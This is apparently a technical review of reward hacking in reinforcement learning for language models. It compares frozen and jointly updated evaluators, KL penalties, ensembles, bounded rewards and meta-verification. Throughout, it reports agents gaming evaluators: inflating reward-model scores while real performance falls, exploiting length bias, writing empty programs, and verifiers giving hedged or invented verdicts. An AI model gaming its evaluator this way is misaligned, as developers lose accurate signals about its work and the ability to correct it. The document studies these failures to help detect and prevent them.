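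More data raises this limit only slowly. If p is 0.01 (a made-up value), 1,000 comparisons support a KL divergence of about 3.0, and 100,000 support about 7.6. A hundred times as much data therefore raises the greatest possible gain by only 58%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and evaluators of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gain grew roughly as the square root of log M, as predicted. The fit was close, though log M without the square root fit about equally well for the smallest evaluator. They selected or reweighted responses that a fixed model had already written, and did not train an agent. Reinforcement learning requires far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a developer shouldn't apply their limit unchanged to a training run.

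Reddy M and Karmakar used reinforcement learning to train an agent against a frozen reward model. The agent's score from the reward model rose, while its real score, measured by running the programs, fell by 90%.

### A frozen evaluator that failed from the start

A frozen evaluator can fail in ways other than drift. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) trained an agent with 1.7 billion parameters on simulated customer-service tasks with rules about how to act. At first the agent failed nearly every task, so it learned almost nothing from the outcomes and had to learn from penalties for breaking the rules. In one version, a program decided the penalties by checking the rules exactly. In the others, the evaluator was the agent's own model, either frozen or updated along with the agent.

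| Source of the penalties | Violations per episode | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rule-checking program | 0.38 | 33% |
| The agent's own model, updated | 0.94 | 0% |
| The agent's own model, frozen | 0.93 | 0% |

Both model-based evaluators caught every violation, and 94% of the actions they flagged were real violations. Since freezing the evaluator made no difference, Li and Shi conclude that the cause was its false-positive rate of about 6%, not its changes during training.

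The design does not support such an exact diagnosis. The 6% is the share of flagged actions that were innocent, not the false-positive rate, which is the share of innocent actions that the evaluator flags. For example, if 94 of 1,000 actions are violations and the evaluator flags those and six others, 6% of its flags are wrong, but it has flagged only 0.7% of the innocent actions. Li and Shi also never varied the error rate, so they cannot tell whether 3% would have been harmless or whether some other difference between the program and the models mattered more.

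The comparison is fragile because each version was run only three times. The program's success rate was 33% with a standard deviation of 47 points, which is what one perfect run and two complete failures would give. Elsewhere in the paper, Li and Shi show that training on penalties alone can teach an agent to do nothing, so this was a difficult setting for any evaluator. The experiment does show that freezing a flawed evaluator was not enough to make it effective. A better test of their explanation would add false alarms to the program's correct verdicts at several rates and find the rate at which the agent stops learning.

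### Remedies that leave the evaluator frozen

The most common remedy is the KL penalty. It requires the developer to keep a copy of the starting model, and it prevents some useful changes along with the harmful ones. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold score depended only on how far the agent had moved from the starting model, regardless of the penalty's strength. The penalty therefore had the same effect as stopping training early, though they caution that this may depend on their training settings.

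Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, found that making the penalty ten times as strong lowered the scores the evaluator gave but improved the responses, as one would expect if the agent had already passed its peak. They also cite work showing that the penalty can fail when an evaluator gives a few responses very high scores they don't deserve, because the agent can then collect a large reward by making those responses only slightly more likely.

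Early stopping needs no extra computation, but the developer has to know when to stop, which usually requires labelling a sample at several checkpoints. The timing need not be perfect. In the worked example, continuing to n = 1,000 instead of stopping at 148 loses only 5% of the gain. Stopping late matters more in reinforcement learning, because without a penalty the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

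An ensemble replaces the single evaluator with several and treats their disagreement as a warning. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested two cautious rules for combining the scores. One takes the lowest score, and the other takes the average and subtracts an amount that grows with the disagreement. If three reward models give a response 2.0, 1.8 and 0.3, the lowest score is 0.3, while the plain average is about 1.4. With either rule, the experiments showed no overoptimization in best-of-n selection, but reinforcement learning also needed a small KL penalty to prevent it completely.

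Training and running an ensemble of reward models takes more compute than using one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces the extra compute by giving one reward model three separate output layers, which worked about as well as three full models. An ensemble still cannot help with errors that all its members share.

Fu and colleagues prefer to bound the reward. They subtract the score of a reference response to the same prompt and pass the difference through the logistic function σ:

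reward = σ( r − r_ref )

A response that scores 2 points above the reference gets a reward of 0.88, while 5 points above gets 0.993 and 10 points above gets 0.99995. The agent therefore has a strong incentive to become better than the reference but very little to gain from extreme scores. The method needs little extra computation, since one reference response per prompt was enough.

The main comparison used a 2-billion-parameter model trained for one pass through the data. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared its responses with those of the starting model, so a win rate of 50% would mean no improvement. After adjustment for length, the agent trained on the raw reward won only 0.1% of the comparisons, and the agent trained on the bounded reward won 70.8%. Averaging the parameters of several reward models into one gave 60.7%. Rescaling the reward by its running minimum and maximum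 gave 67.0%, but clipping it to within one standard deviation of its running average gave 0%, so limiting the reward is not enough by itself. The clipped version may have failed because its ceiling could rise along with the average.

The bounded reward keeps the evaluator's ranking of responses, including its mistakes. It also helped less with group relative policy optimization. Fu and colleagues think this is because much of the benefit comes from stabilizing the network that predicts future rewards in other algorithms, which this algorithm lacks. The way it normalizes rewards within each group may also contribute. If two responses in a group of four score 5 points above the reference and the other two score 10 points above, their bounded rewards are almost equal. But subtracting the mean and dividing by the tiny standard deviation gives weights of −1 and +1, the same as the raw scores would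 give.

Fu and colleagues found that the agent stayed good for longer with their method, so the developer could stop training when the reward levelled off. The method is therefore a useful addition to early stopping, but their evidence comes from a language model's judgements, which style could also influence. Developers also need a better measure than the evaluator to tune the strength of a KL penalty and the weight on an ensemble's disagreement. A developer with a limited budget should probably pay for the labelled sample first.

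### When a frozen evaluator is enough

Some frozen evaluators stay effective throughout training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained an agent with 1.7 billion parameters for 100 steps against a frozen judge that gave the probability that an answer was correct. The developers had adjusted those probabilities using answers from four other models. They checked all 25,600 of the agent's answers against an answer key and found that the agent had not inflated its score, since the average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below its true accuracy throughout.

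However, the test was mild. In 57% of the groups of eight answers that the agent trained on, the answers were all correct or all incorrect, so the judge's scores gave the agent almost nothing to learn from. A longer run on problems of medium difficulty would have tested the judge harder.

*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports somewhat longer training. In every run that trained normally, the frozen evaluator stayed about equally good at ranking right answers above wrong ones over 310 steps. But every run that used the evaluator's continuous score as the reward got worse later on, because the score still depended on response length and the agent exploited this. Responses grew longer or shorter depending on how strongly the developers had corrected for length. An evaluator can therefore keep ranking answers well even when its exact scores are unsafe to maximise.

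Freezing the evaluator is safest when it is a program that checks exactly what the developer wants, because its accuracy does not depend on how familiar the outputs are. A learned evaluator can be enough for a short run that changes the agent only slightly, provided that someone checks the evaluator on labelled samples and stops training when its accuracy falls. If the agent is still not good enough at that point, more training against the same evaluator is unlikely to help, and the developer needs to improve the evaluator.

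## Updating the agent and the evaluator together

A developer who finds that a frozen evaluator has stopped helping can improve it and then resume training. Joint training instead updates the evaluator throughout the run, every few steps or at every step. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017, using labels from people. In later work on language models, the labels often come from programs and other models, which are fast enough to correct the evaluator at every step.

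Updating an evaluator does not always improve it. If the labels it is trained on are wrong, or only repeat the agent's own judgments, the evaluator learns to approve the agent's mistakes. The methods below differ mainly in where the labels come from.

### A training step in Cooper

The Cooper algorithm of Hong and colleagues starts with VerifyRM, a reward model of 1.5 billion parameters that scores a solution given the problem and a reference answer. To train it, they collected solutions from eleven language models and had both a rule-based checker, Math-Verify, and another language model mark each solution as right or wrong. They kept the 58,700 solutions that received the same mark from both.

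Joint training then repeats the following steps:

1. The agent writes 16 solutions to a problem, and the reward model gives each one a score between 0 and 1.
2. Group relative policy optimization compares the 16 scores and updates the agent.
3. The algorithm picks at random one of the solutions that Math-Verify accepts.
4. An assistant model gives that solution a wrong answer, and has to try again if Math-Verify accepts the result.
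5. The reward model gets an update on the pair.

The update in the last step minimises the loss that Ouyang and colleagues used for human preferences, with a right and a wrong solution in place of the two ranked responses:

−log σ( R(q, a, o⁺) − R(q, a, o⁻) )

where q is the problem, a the reference answer, o⁺ the right solution, o⁻ the wrong one, and R the reward model's raw score, to which step 1 applies σ. If the right solution already scores 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13. If the two scores are equal it is 0.69, and if the right solution scores 2 points lower it is 2.13. The loss is also steeper for pairs in the wrong order. A pair that the reward model ranks wrongly by 2 points pushes the scores apart about seven times as hard as a pair that it ranks correctly by 2 points.

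An assistant writes the wrong solutions, even though the agent makes plenty of mistakes itself, because Math-Verify often rejects right solutions. On the mathematics part of a benchmark called VerifyBench, Math-Verify accepted 360 solutions, of which 345 were right, so its precision was 96%. It rejected 738 others, including 204 of the 549 right ones, so its recall was only 63%. If the algorithm had used rejected solutions as its wrong examples, more than a quarter of them would have been mislabelled at this rate, and the reward model would have learned to penalize unusual formatting.

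The algorithm skips the reward model's update for any problem where it cannot build a valid pair. The reward model therefore learns nothing from problems where Math-Verify accepts none of the agent's solutions, but it still scores the agent's attempts at them.

### What the updates achieved

Hong and colleagues trained two small language models on 10,000 mathematics problems with three different rewards. The figures are average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

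| Reward during training | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 54.93% | 38.50% |
| Math-Verify's verdict | 57.48% | 42.19% |
| Frozen VerifyRM | 38.91% | 24.80% |
| Updated VerifyRM (Cooper) | 58.02% | 42.69% |

(The five scores behind the 38.91% actually average 29.17%, so the collapse was probably worse than the printed figure suggests.)

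With the frozen reward model, the Qwen run seemed to go well until about step 120. Then the average reward jumped to nearly 1.0 while accuracy on MATH500, one of the five tests, fell from 58% to below 52%. The trained model's reported score on that test is even lower, at 29.7%. With the updated reward model, the average reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy on MATH500 reached 58.05%.

The updates clearly prevented a disaster, but using Math-Verify's verdict as the reward would also have prevented it, so it is less clear that the updates were worthwhile. Cooper beat that simpler method by only 0.54 percentage points for the Qwen model and 0.50 for the Llama model. Differences this small could come from chance variation between training runs, and Cooper also requires a trained reward model and an assistant model.

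Hong and colleagues also report that the reward model's accuracy on VerifyBench stayed close to 89.7% throughout training, which shows that the updates did not make it worse at judging ordinary solutions. But VerifyBench is a fixed test, so the agent's accuracy is better evidence of how well the reward model judged new solutions.

It is also unclear why the updates worked, because the training pairs never contain the solutions the agent used to exploit the reward model. Hong and colleagues believe that the reward model adapts as the agent changes and closes off exploits before they accumulate. The pairs may also help because of how they are made. The assistant changes a correct solution so that it reaches a different answer, so the two solutions probably share most of their style. The reward model must then use the answer to separate them, which would make many stylistic tricks less effective.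 Or a reward model that keeps changing may simply be harder to exploit, whatever it learns. A run that updated the reward model on pairs made from old solutions would help distinguish these explanations.

### Other tests of frozen and updated evaluators

Four other studies compare an evaluator that stays the same with one that changes during training, in quite different settings.

Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, train language models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on reasoning problems without an answer key. Each model acts as both the agent, which writes solutions, and the verifier. When a large share of the solutions agree, the majority answer becomes the label for training both roles. When few agree, the verifier checks the most common answers, and the algorithm skips the problem if none of them passes. When agreement falls between these levels,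 the majority answer is used to train the agent without involving the verifier.

*Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum, 2025) uses video games and simulated robots. Its evaluator uses an agent's results in a few short test scenarios to predict how many points the agent will earn from other starting positions. The agent learns from the points it actually earns, minus a penalty when the prediction is wrong.

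In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026), an agent and a critic with 8 billion parameters each work on creative writing and research reports, which no program can check. The critic comments on the agent's draft, and the agent revises it. A large frozen judge then scores the critic on whether it found a real weakness, whether the agent followed the advice, and whether that aspect of the text improved. Afterwards, the agent trains to prefer its better revisions to its first drafts.

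In *When the Critic Falls Behind*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) improve the agent's harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control logic around a language model, without changing any model's parameters. They use a rubric, a list of criteria for good behaviour, to identify the agent's weaknesses and guide each round of changes. In the updated version, the rubric gains a criterion when a new kind of failure appears, and the criterion becomes inactive once that failure stops.

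| Study | What stayed frozen or changed | Result | Source of truth in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The verifier | Its rate of correct verdicts rose with updates and fell without them | The model's own majority vote |
| Deshmukh and colleagues | The evaluator that predicts points | With a frozen evaluator, smaller errors cost the agent points; with updates, the agent kept nearly all its points | Points earned in the game |
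| Kim and colleagues | The critic, trained once or in three rounds | 75.96 with one training stage, 76.72 with three rounds (WritingBench score) | A frozen judge with 120 billion parameters |
| Chen and colleagues | The rubric | 44.4% success on unseen tasks with the first rubric, 53.7% with a changing one | The benchmark's own checks |

All four favour updating, but they differ in how firmly they support it.

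The games provide the cleanest comparison, with 20 random seeds for each setting. They also come with a proof. Let J be the agent's expected points, E the evaluator's squared error, and β the weight of the penalty, so that training maximises J − βE. Suppose agent 1 is the best one for a weight β₁ and agent 2 is the best one for a larger weight β₂. Then

J₁ − β₁E₁ ≥ J₂ − β₁E₂ and J₂ − β₂E₂ ≥ J₁ − β₂E₁

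Adding the two inequalities gives (β₂ − β₁)(E₁ − E₂) ≥ 0, so agent 2's error is no larger than agent 1's. The first inequality then gives J₁ − J₂ ≥ β₁(E₁ − E₂) ≥ 0, so agent 2 earns no more points than agent 1. With a frozen evaluator, a heavier penalty can never earn the agent more points, and usually earns it fewer. The agent can reduce the error only by moving towards behaviour that the evaluator already predicts well, even if other behaviour would earn more.

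Updating the evaluator avoids this result because the same behaviour can become easier to predict as the evaluator learns. In Deshmukh and colleagues' experiments, agents trained with an updated evaluator earned close to what they would have earned without any penalty, while the errors generally stayed low. The evaluator also learned from the results of several recent agents, not just the newest, so it saw more varied behaviour. This problem differs from reward hacking because the agent always received its true points and so could not profit from the evaluator's mistakes.

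The writing experiments are closer to the way developers train language models, but the gain from updating was small. Training the critic once had already raised the WritingBench score from 72.33 to 75.96, and the three rounds of updates added 0.76. Even so, in a blind comparison on 50 prompts, three annotators preferred the version with the updated critic on 36 and the other version on 5.

In the three-round version, the agent also trained in three rounds, so its later training examples came from an already improved agent, whereas all the examples in the single-stage version came from the original agent. Some of the gain may therefore come from the agent's fresher data rather than the critic's updates. Training the agent in three rounds but the critic only once would separate the two effects.

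Another experiment by Kim and colleagues supports their explanation more directly. They trained three critics the same way for three different agents, then used each one separately to train the 8-billion-parameter agent. The critic trained for that agent produced a score of 75.96. The critics trained for agents with 4 and 3 billion parameters produced scores of 75.08 and 74.62, both below the 75.41 from a much larger critic with no special training. If a critic fits one agent better than another, it will probably fit the same agent less well after that agent changes.

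Chen and colleagues found the largest difference, and their updated rubric did better than the frozen one in all five task areas. They emphasise that the frozen rubric did worse on average than no rubric (44.4% against 45.8%), and conclude that outdated criteria can be harmful. The results for individual areas do not support this very well, because the frozen rubric was better than none in three of the five, and large losses in office tasks and coding lowered the average. Outdated criteria seem to be harmful in some kinds of work and mildly useful in others.

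Every change to the harness also had to raise the success rate on a separate set of tasks before it could take effect, which limited the damage a poor rubric could do. An agent that trains directly on an evaluator's scores lacks this protection.

### How joint training degenerates

An agent and an evaluator that learn from each other can also get worse together. Wang and colleagues argue in their survey that the two often stabilize shared blind spots instead of removing them. The result may look like success in the training metrics, because the agent's reward is high and the evaluator's predictions agree with its labels.

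Training on majority votes shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent writes 16 solutions to a problem, and nine of them contain the same wrong answer. The vote labels this answer as right, so the update makes it more common. In the next round, perhaps 12 of the 16 solutions contain it, giving the wrong answer a larger majority. The training data can't correct the error because they consist of the agent's own answers.

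When Li and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model on majority votes alone, its accuracy on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition fell from 7.8% to 3.3%. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts was right fell from 31.6% to 17.6%, so the model had also lost right answers it used to find occasionally. Averaged over all six tests, accuracy rose slightly, from 31.3% to 32.7%, but the chance of at least one right answer in 16 attempts fell from 63.3% to 51.3%. Training on its own majority votes seems to have made the model more consistent without making it much more accurate.

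A different kind of collapse can occur when a system earns reward for judging solutions as well as for writing them. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, train a single language model to write computer programs and to compare pairs of its own programs. Test cases establish which programs are correct. As the agent, the model earns 1 if its program passes every test and 0 otherwise. As the verifier, it gives each of the two programs a score v between 0 and 1, and earns

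½ × the sum, over both programs, of (1 − |v − y|), counting only scores with |v − y| ≤ 0.2

where y is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one.

Singh and colleagues warn that if the verifier trains on pairs of wrong programs, the model may start to write empty or obviously broken ones. For example, the verifier might recognise only 70% of ordinary wrong programs, because many look plausible, but recognise every empty one. The model can then earn the verifier's full reward by writing programs that are obviously wrong.

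The verifier's reward applies to its verdicts, but it also affects the programs indirectly. Both roles use the same parameters, so an update for one role also changes the other. On hard problems, the agent's own reward may do little to oppose this change. If every program in a group fails, they all earn 0, so an empty program scores the same as a serious attempt.

Singh and colleagues prevent this by training the verifier on a pair of programs only if at least one is correct. If the model writes only empty programs, there are no such pairs and the verifier gets no reward. The verifier therefore learns only from groups that contain a correct program. In these groups, failed programs score below the average, so the agent's own update makes them less likely. However, the verifier gets no practice on problems that are still too hard for the agent.

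The limit of 0.2 in the verifier's reward addresses another shortcut. Without it, a verifier could give every program a score of 0.5 and always earn half the maximum reward. If half the programs are right and the verifier can't tell which, no other score earns more on average, so it has no incentive to give scores closer to 0 or 1. With the limit, a score of 0.5 earns nothing. The disadvantage is that the reward no longer encourages scores that reflect the verifier's uncertainty. A verifier that estimates a 60% chance that a program is correct earns the most on average by giving it a score of 1.

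Singh and colleagues describe both collapses as dangers of a naive version of their method, so their account is better evidence of how joint training can fail than of how often it does. In both collapses, the verifier's reward is high or safe while its verdicts are useless for choosing between serious attempts, so a developer who watched only that reward could miss them. The developer could detect the empty programs by separately measuring the share of programs that pass the tests, and the safe bets by checking the spread of the verifier's scores.

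### One network in both roles

The algorithms of Hong et al. and Deshmukh et al. keep the agent and the evaluator in separate networks. So does *RL Tango* (2025), which trains on reasoning questions that come with answers. It updates one language model, the generator, and then another, the verifier, each for a fixed number of steps, and repeats. The verifier comments on the generator's solution step by step in ordinary language.

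Other developers use one network for both roles, partly to save memory and computation. In *URPO*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a model with 7 billion parameters as both "player" and "referee". The model learns in a single training loop from open-ended instructions, problems with checkable answers, and pairs of responses with one marked as preferred. It needs no separate reward model because it grades its own responses.

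The combined model scored 44.84 on AlpacaEval, which tests how well models follow instructions, compared with 42.24 for a version that used a separate reward model. Its average on reasoning tests was 35.66, compared with 32.66. It was also a slightly better evaluator than the separate reward model, scoring 85.15 against 83.55 on RewardBench, which tests whether evaluators prefer the better of two responses.

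These results suggest that practice in judging can improve a model's own work. Singh and colleagues found the same in programming. They gave every version eight attempts per problem. The ordinary agent used all eight to write programs, while the combined model used four to write programs and four to compare them. The combined model still solved more problems on the first attempt in all three tests, by 2.9, 2.7 and 8.7 percentage points.

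Sharing a network also gives the developer less control. A developer can freeze a separate evaluator, return it to an earlier checkpoint, or train it further without affecting the agent. When the two share a network, every update to the agent also changes the evaluator, so the developer has to save a separate copy to keep a fixed evaluator. Training signals meant only for the evaluator also reach the agent at every step, rather than once per round as in DeepSeekMath-V2.

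The agent and evaluator are also more likely to make the same errors. If a model treats a false lemma as true, it may use the lemma in a proof and then accept the proof when it acts as the referee. Singh and colleagues cite earlier work in which models were biased towards approving their own solutions, including wrong ones. They found that asking the model to compare two solutions reduces the problem. When a model graded solutions one at a time, it often gave most of them the highest score. In one case it gave 12 of 16 programs 10 out of 10 and chose one that was too slow, but it chose a correct program when it compared them in pairs. Comparison cannot help, however, when both solutions contain an error that the model does not recognise.

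A shared network can be better at checking answers than at producing them, but developers can't rely on that advantage for every problem. Li and colleagues found that their model was generally better at checking, but that the advantage depended on how much its solutions agreed with each other. When agreement was low, letting the verifier choose the answer improved the accuracy of the labels by up to about 5 percentage points compared with a majority vote. The advantage was close to zero at medium agreement, and it disappeared at high agreement because the majority was already reliable. They therefore use the verifier to choose labels only when agreement is low.

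### The outside anchor

In nearly all the successful cases, some of the training signal comes from a source that neither the agent nor the evaluator can change. Hong and colleagues use reference answers and a strict checker, Singh and colleagues use test cases, Deshmukh and colleagues use the points earned in a game, and Chen and colleagues use the benchmark's own checks. Lu and colleagues use preference data and problems with checkable answers alongside the open-ended instructions. Kim and colleagues use a frozen judge, which can be wrong but does not become more lenient as the agent and the critic change.

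An anchor of this kind pushes the evaluator to correct an error even when the error benefits the agent. The anchor does not have to cover every case. Math-Verify misses more than a third of correct solutions, but Cooper still works because it relies on Math-Verify mainly to identify correct solutions, and the ones Math-Verify accepts are usually correct.

Fresh data also matter. Singh and colleagues trained one version of their verifier on programs the original model wrote before training, and another on programs from the current model. Both versions used test cases as their anchor and updated the verifier throughout. The version trained on current programs did better on all three tests. An evaluator therefore benefits from labels that are both reliable and up to date, and regular updates on old data do not fully replace them.

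The need for an anchor limits what joint training can offer. If a program can check every answer with little compute, the developer can often use its verdict as the reward, and the results of Hong and colleagues suggest that a jointly trained evaluator adds little. Joint training is more useful when a reliable anchor covers only part of the work or costs too much to use on every output, because the evaluator can then extend the anchor's verdicts to the remaining cases. None of these experiments measures how far the evaluator can extend those verdicts before it becomes unreliable.

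The experiments of Li and colleagues come closest to success without an anchor, since training used only the model's own answers. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the full method reached an average accuracy of 42.5%, compared with 32.7% for majority votes alone and 45.6% for training with an answer key. However, the method also rewards variety in the length of solutions, so the verifier does not account for the whole gain. The method also depends on being able to count identical final answers, and on the majority usually being right when most solutions agree. These conditions hold for many mathematics problems, but not for essays or research plans, where no two answers are identical, or for questions the model consistently gets wrong.

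For work that no program can check, the evidence comes mainly from Kim and colleagues, who used a frozen judge as an anchor. To test whether their results depended on this judge, they had a model from another company rescore 800 revisions. The two judges chose the same best revision for 89.5% of prompts. This makes it less likely that the critic learned the peculiarities of one judge, although the two judges may share some weaknesses. The experiment also lasted only three rounds. In a longer run, the agent and the critic could both learn to exploit the frozen judge. Updating the critic would not prevent this, because its reward comes from the same judge.

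The open-ended instructions in *URPO* are another partial case. The model grades its own responses to them, but it also learns to grade from preference data and checkable problems. The better AlpacaEval score is a hopeful sign that this training carries over to the open-ended instructions. But a language model also grades AlpacaEval, so the test may miss errors that language models share.

So far, these experiments give little reason to expect that joint training would keep an evaluator accurate on tasks with no outside source of correct answers. A developer could test this by training on problems with known answers and withholding the answers to a growing share of them. If the evaluator remained accurate on the problems whose answers were withheld, even when only a few others had answers, a small set of answers might be enough for a much larger range of tasks. If its accuracy fell as soon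 as these problems differed in kind from the rest, developers would need reliable labels for every kind of task on which they train the agent.

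## Giving the evaluator training signals of its own

Joint training keeps the evaluator up to date but doesn't necessarily put it ahead of the agent. To put it ahead, a developer can give the evaluator labels, tools or practice that the agent does not get.

General ability is a poor substitute for this extra training. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had eleven language models write proofs for 31 doctoral-level problems and grade other proofs of the same problems. Skill at writing proofs hardly predicted overall skill at grading them (a rank correlation of 0.21). The models that wrote better proofs caught more of the flawed ones, but the best proof writer also rejected nearly half of the valid proofs.

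| Signal for the evaluator | What it adds | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels | Verdicts, and sometimes explanations, from people who can follow the work | Experts' time, which grows as errors become subtler |
| Reference answers | A known solution to compare with the agent's work | Somebody must already have solved the problem |
| Tools that the agent lacks | Results that the agent's wording cannot change, such as the output of a program | Tools can check only some claims, and they have bugs |
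| Deliberately corrupted examples | Cheap errors whose location the developer already knows | Planted errors may be easier to spot than the agent's own |
| Outputs of past agents | Practice on old exploits, so that the evaluator does not forget them | Training time spent on errors that the agent may no longer make |
| A second evaluator that checks the first | A check on the reasons behind a verdict | More labels and compute, and the two may share blind spots |

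Developers can combine these signals, as the proposed oversight league would. DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, combines expert labels with a second evaluator.

### Full marks for invented errors

Shao and colleagues started with 17,503 competition problems that require proofs. At first, they rewarded the verifier only for following the required format and for giving proofs scores close to an expert's.

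This reward doesn't take into account the list of problems that the verifier writes before giving the score. Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that could be zero, and the expert gives it 0.5. A verifier that also gives 0.5 earns the full reward, even if it misses the division and wrongly reports that the proof omits a case. Training can therefore produce a verifier whose scores are accurate but whose criticisms are invented. An agent that uses those criticisms to repair its proof will fix the wrong thing.

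Shao and colleagues' answer was meta-verification. A second evaluator, the meta-verifier, reads the problem, the proof and the verifier's analysis, then judges whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. To train it, experts graded a set of analyses on the scale used for proofs (0, 0.5 or 1). The verifier's reward then became

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

where R_format and R_score are the original rewards for the format and the score, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's grade. In the example, the invented complaint should get an R_meta of 0, so the verifier earns nothing even though its score was right. A good explanation can't make up for a bad score either. A verifier that points out the division by zero but gives the proof 0 instead of 0.5 earns at most 0.5.

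The idea of grading criticism already existed. *CriticEval* (2024) called it meta-feedback and described it as necessary for improving a model's critiques. *ScalePRM* (2025) has one model review another's step-by-step verification and instructs it to watch for steps with the correct label but a wrong explanation. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses human critiques to train a reward model that writes out its reasoning. The program deletes the final choice from each of the reward model's critiques before a frozen second model checks it, so the check covers only the reasoning.

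Adding meta-verification to the DeepSeekMath-V2 verifier's training raised the average quality grade of its analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before. The quality grades came from the meta-verifier, whose grades had also been part of the verifier's reward, so some of the rise may come from the verifier learning to write what the meta-verifier grades highly. Expert grades on a fresh sample of analyses would show how much.

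Kong and colleagues provide a more independent test of the same idea. Their meta-verifier compares each analysis with an expert's notes on the same proof, a fairly easy task, and it agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. They rewarded one verifier for its verdicts alone and a second for its explanations as well. On 94 proofs held out from training, the second verifier caught 72.1% of the flawed proofs, compared with 67.3% for the first, and accepted slightly more of the valid ones. This suggests that rewarding explanations can improve verdicts too, although the difference is fewer than five proofs.

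They also found that the models often reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. When an analysis had to match the expert's explanation as well as the verdict, the share of flawed proofs that the eleven models caught fell by an average of 12.3 percentage points.

### Replacing the human annotators

As an agent improves, its errors become harder to find, and experts need longer to label its proofs. Shao and colleagues first had the verifier write several analyses of each proof to help the experts. They noticed that more analyses were more likely to turn up a real flaw, and that confirming a reported flaw was easier than finding one. They then automated the labelling:

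1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a new proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a problem, the program runs m meta-verification checks. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm the problem.
3. The program looks at the analyses that gave the lowest score. If at least k of them are valid, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no reported problem survives the checks, the proof gets the label 1.
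5. In all other cases, the program discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

For example, suppose n = 16, m = 5 and k = 2 (invented values). Two analyses score a proof 0, three score it 0.5 and eleven score it 1. If the checks confirm both analyses that gave 0, the label is 0. If they confirm only one, the program does not assign a label, even though the proof may contain a real error. The proof gets the label 1 only if the checks reject all five analyses that scored it below 1.

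The labels then train the next version of the verifier on proofs that the agent has just written. In the example, a single label takes up to 25 checks and 16 analyses, and the verifier learns to reach the same verdict in one pass. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human annotation entirely.

### How much repeated checking can find

If one pass finds a flaw with probability p, then n independent passes find it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If a single pass finds a subtle flaw 20% of the time, 16 passes find it 97% of the time. But if each pass has a 2% chance of reporting a flaw in a sound proof, 16 passes raise at least one false alarm for 28% of sound proofs.

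This is why the alarms need checking. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a single meta-verification check confirms 90% of real flaws and 20% of false alarms. A majority of five independent checks then confirms 99% of the real flaws and only 6% of the false alarms.

| | One pass | 16 passes | 16 passes, with every alarm checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of reporting a flaw in a flawed proof | 20% | 97% | 97% |
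| Chance of reporting a flaw in a sound proof | 2% | 28% | 2% |

Requiring two confirmed analyses instead of one makes the labels even safer. If every complaint gives the same score, about 86% of the flawed proofs get the correct low label, 12% go to an expert or are lost, and 3% wrongly get a 1. Fewer than one sound proof in 5,000 gets a low label. The stricter rule therefore loses some data but adds no wrong labels.

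A majority vote among the 16 analyses would be much worse, accepting this kind of flawed proof more than 99% of the time. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a system in which many agents work on research mathematics, avoids majority votes for a similar reason. It rejects a proof for a single concrete fatal defect, however many reviewers approve of the proof in general terms.

The arithmetic depends on the passes being independent. Suppose that 30% of flawed proofs contain an error that the verifier never detects, perhaps because it accepts a false lemma. No number of passes can then catch more than 70% of the flawed proofs, so a failure to refute a proof is evidence that it is correct but does not establish it. The labelling procedure also gives these undetected flawed proofs a 1, which trains the next verifier to accept them. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes a protocol for economic theory,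 warns of the same problem when the proposer and the verifier share a flawed lemma.

Kong and colleagues' results show that repeated passes by the same verifier can be far from independent. A single pass accepted 23.0% of flawed proofs and 81.4% of valid ones. When all eight passes had to accept a proof, those shares fell to 15% and 79.4%. If the passes had been independent, fewer than one flawed proof in 100,000 and only 19% of valid proofs would have been accepted. Repetition was worthwhile here, but it could not remove errors that the verifier makes nearly every time.

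Verification passes that look at different things may be less likely to miss the same errors. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) describes a procedure that checks the whole proof, then its halves, then its quarters, and so on, and rejects the proof as soon as it finds an error. Four rounds need at most 15 checks. Checking a small piece may reveal a slip that the verifier would miss in a long proof, but it probably won't expose a false lemma that the verifier accepts. A developer can estimate how many flawed proofs still get through by having experts grade a random sample of the proofs that the procedure accepted.

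### The evidence for DeepSeekMath-V2

The developers of DeepSeekMath-V2 ran the reported checks themselves. Shao and colleagues state that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment, but they give no figure. Their model beat GPT-5-Thinking-High and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems of their own, but their final verifier did the grading, which gives an advantage to a model trained to satisfy earlier versions of that verifier.

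The competition results are stronger evidence because mathematicians assessed the proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. For each of the hardest problems, it started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 analyses to check each one. It then revised the best proofs until one passed all 64 checks or it reached 16 rounds. Every problem it fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 checks, so the checks were informative on these competitions.

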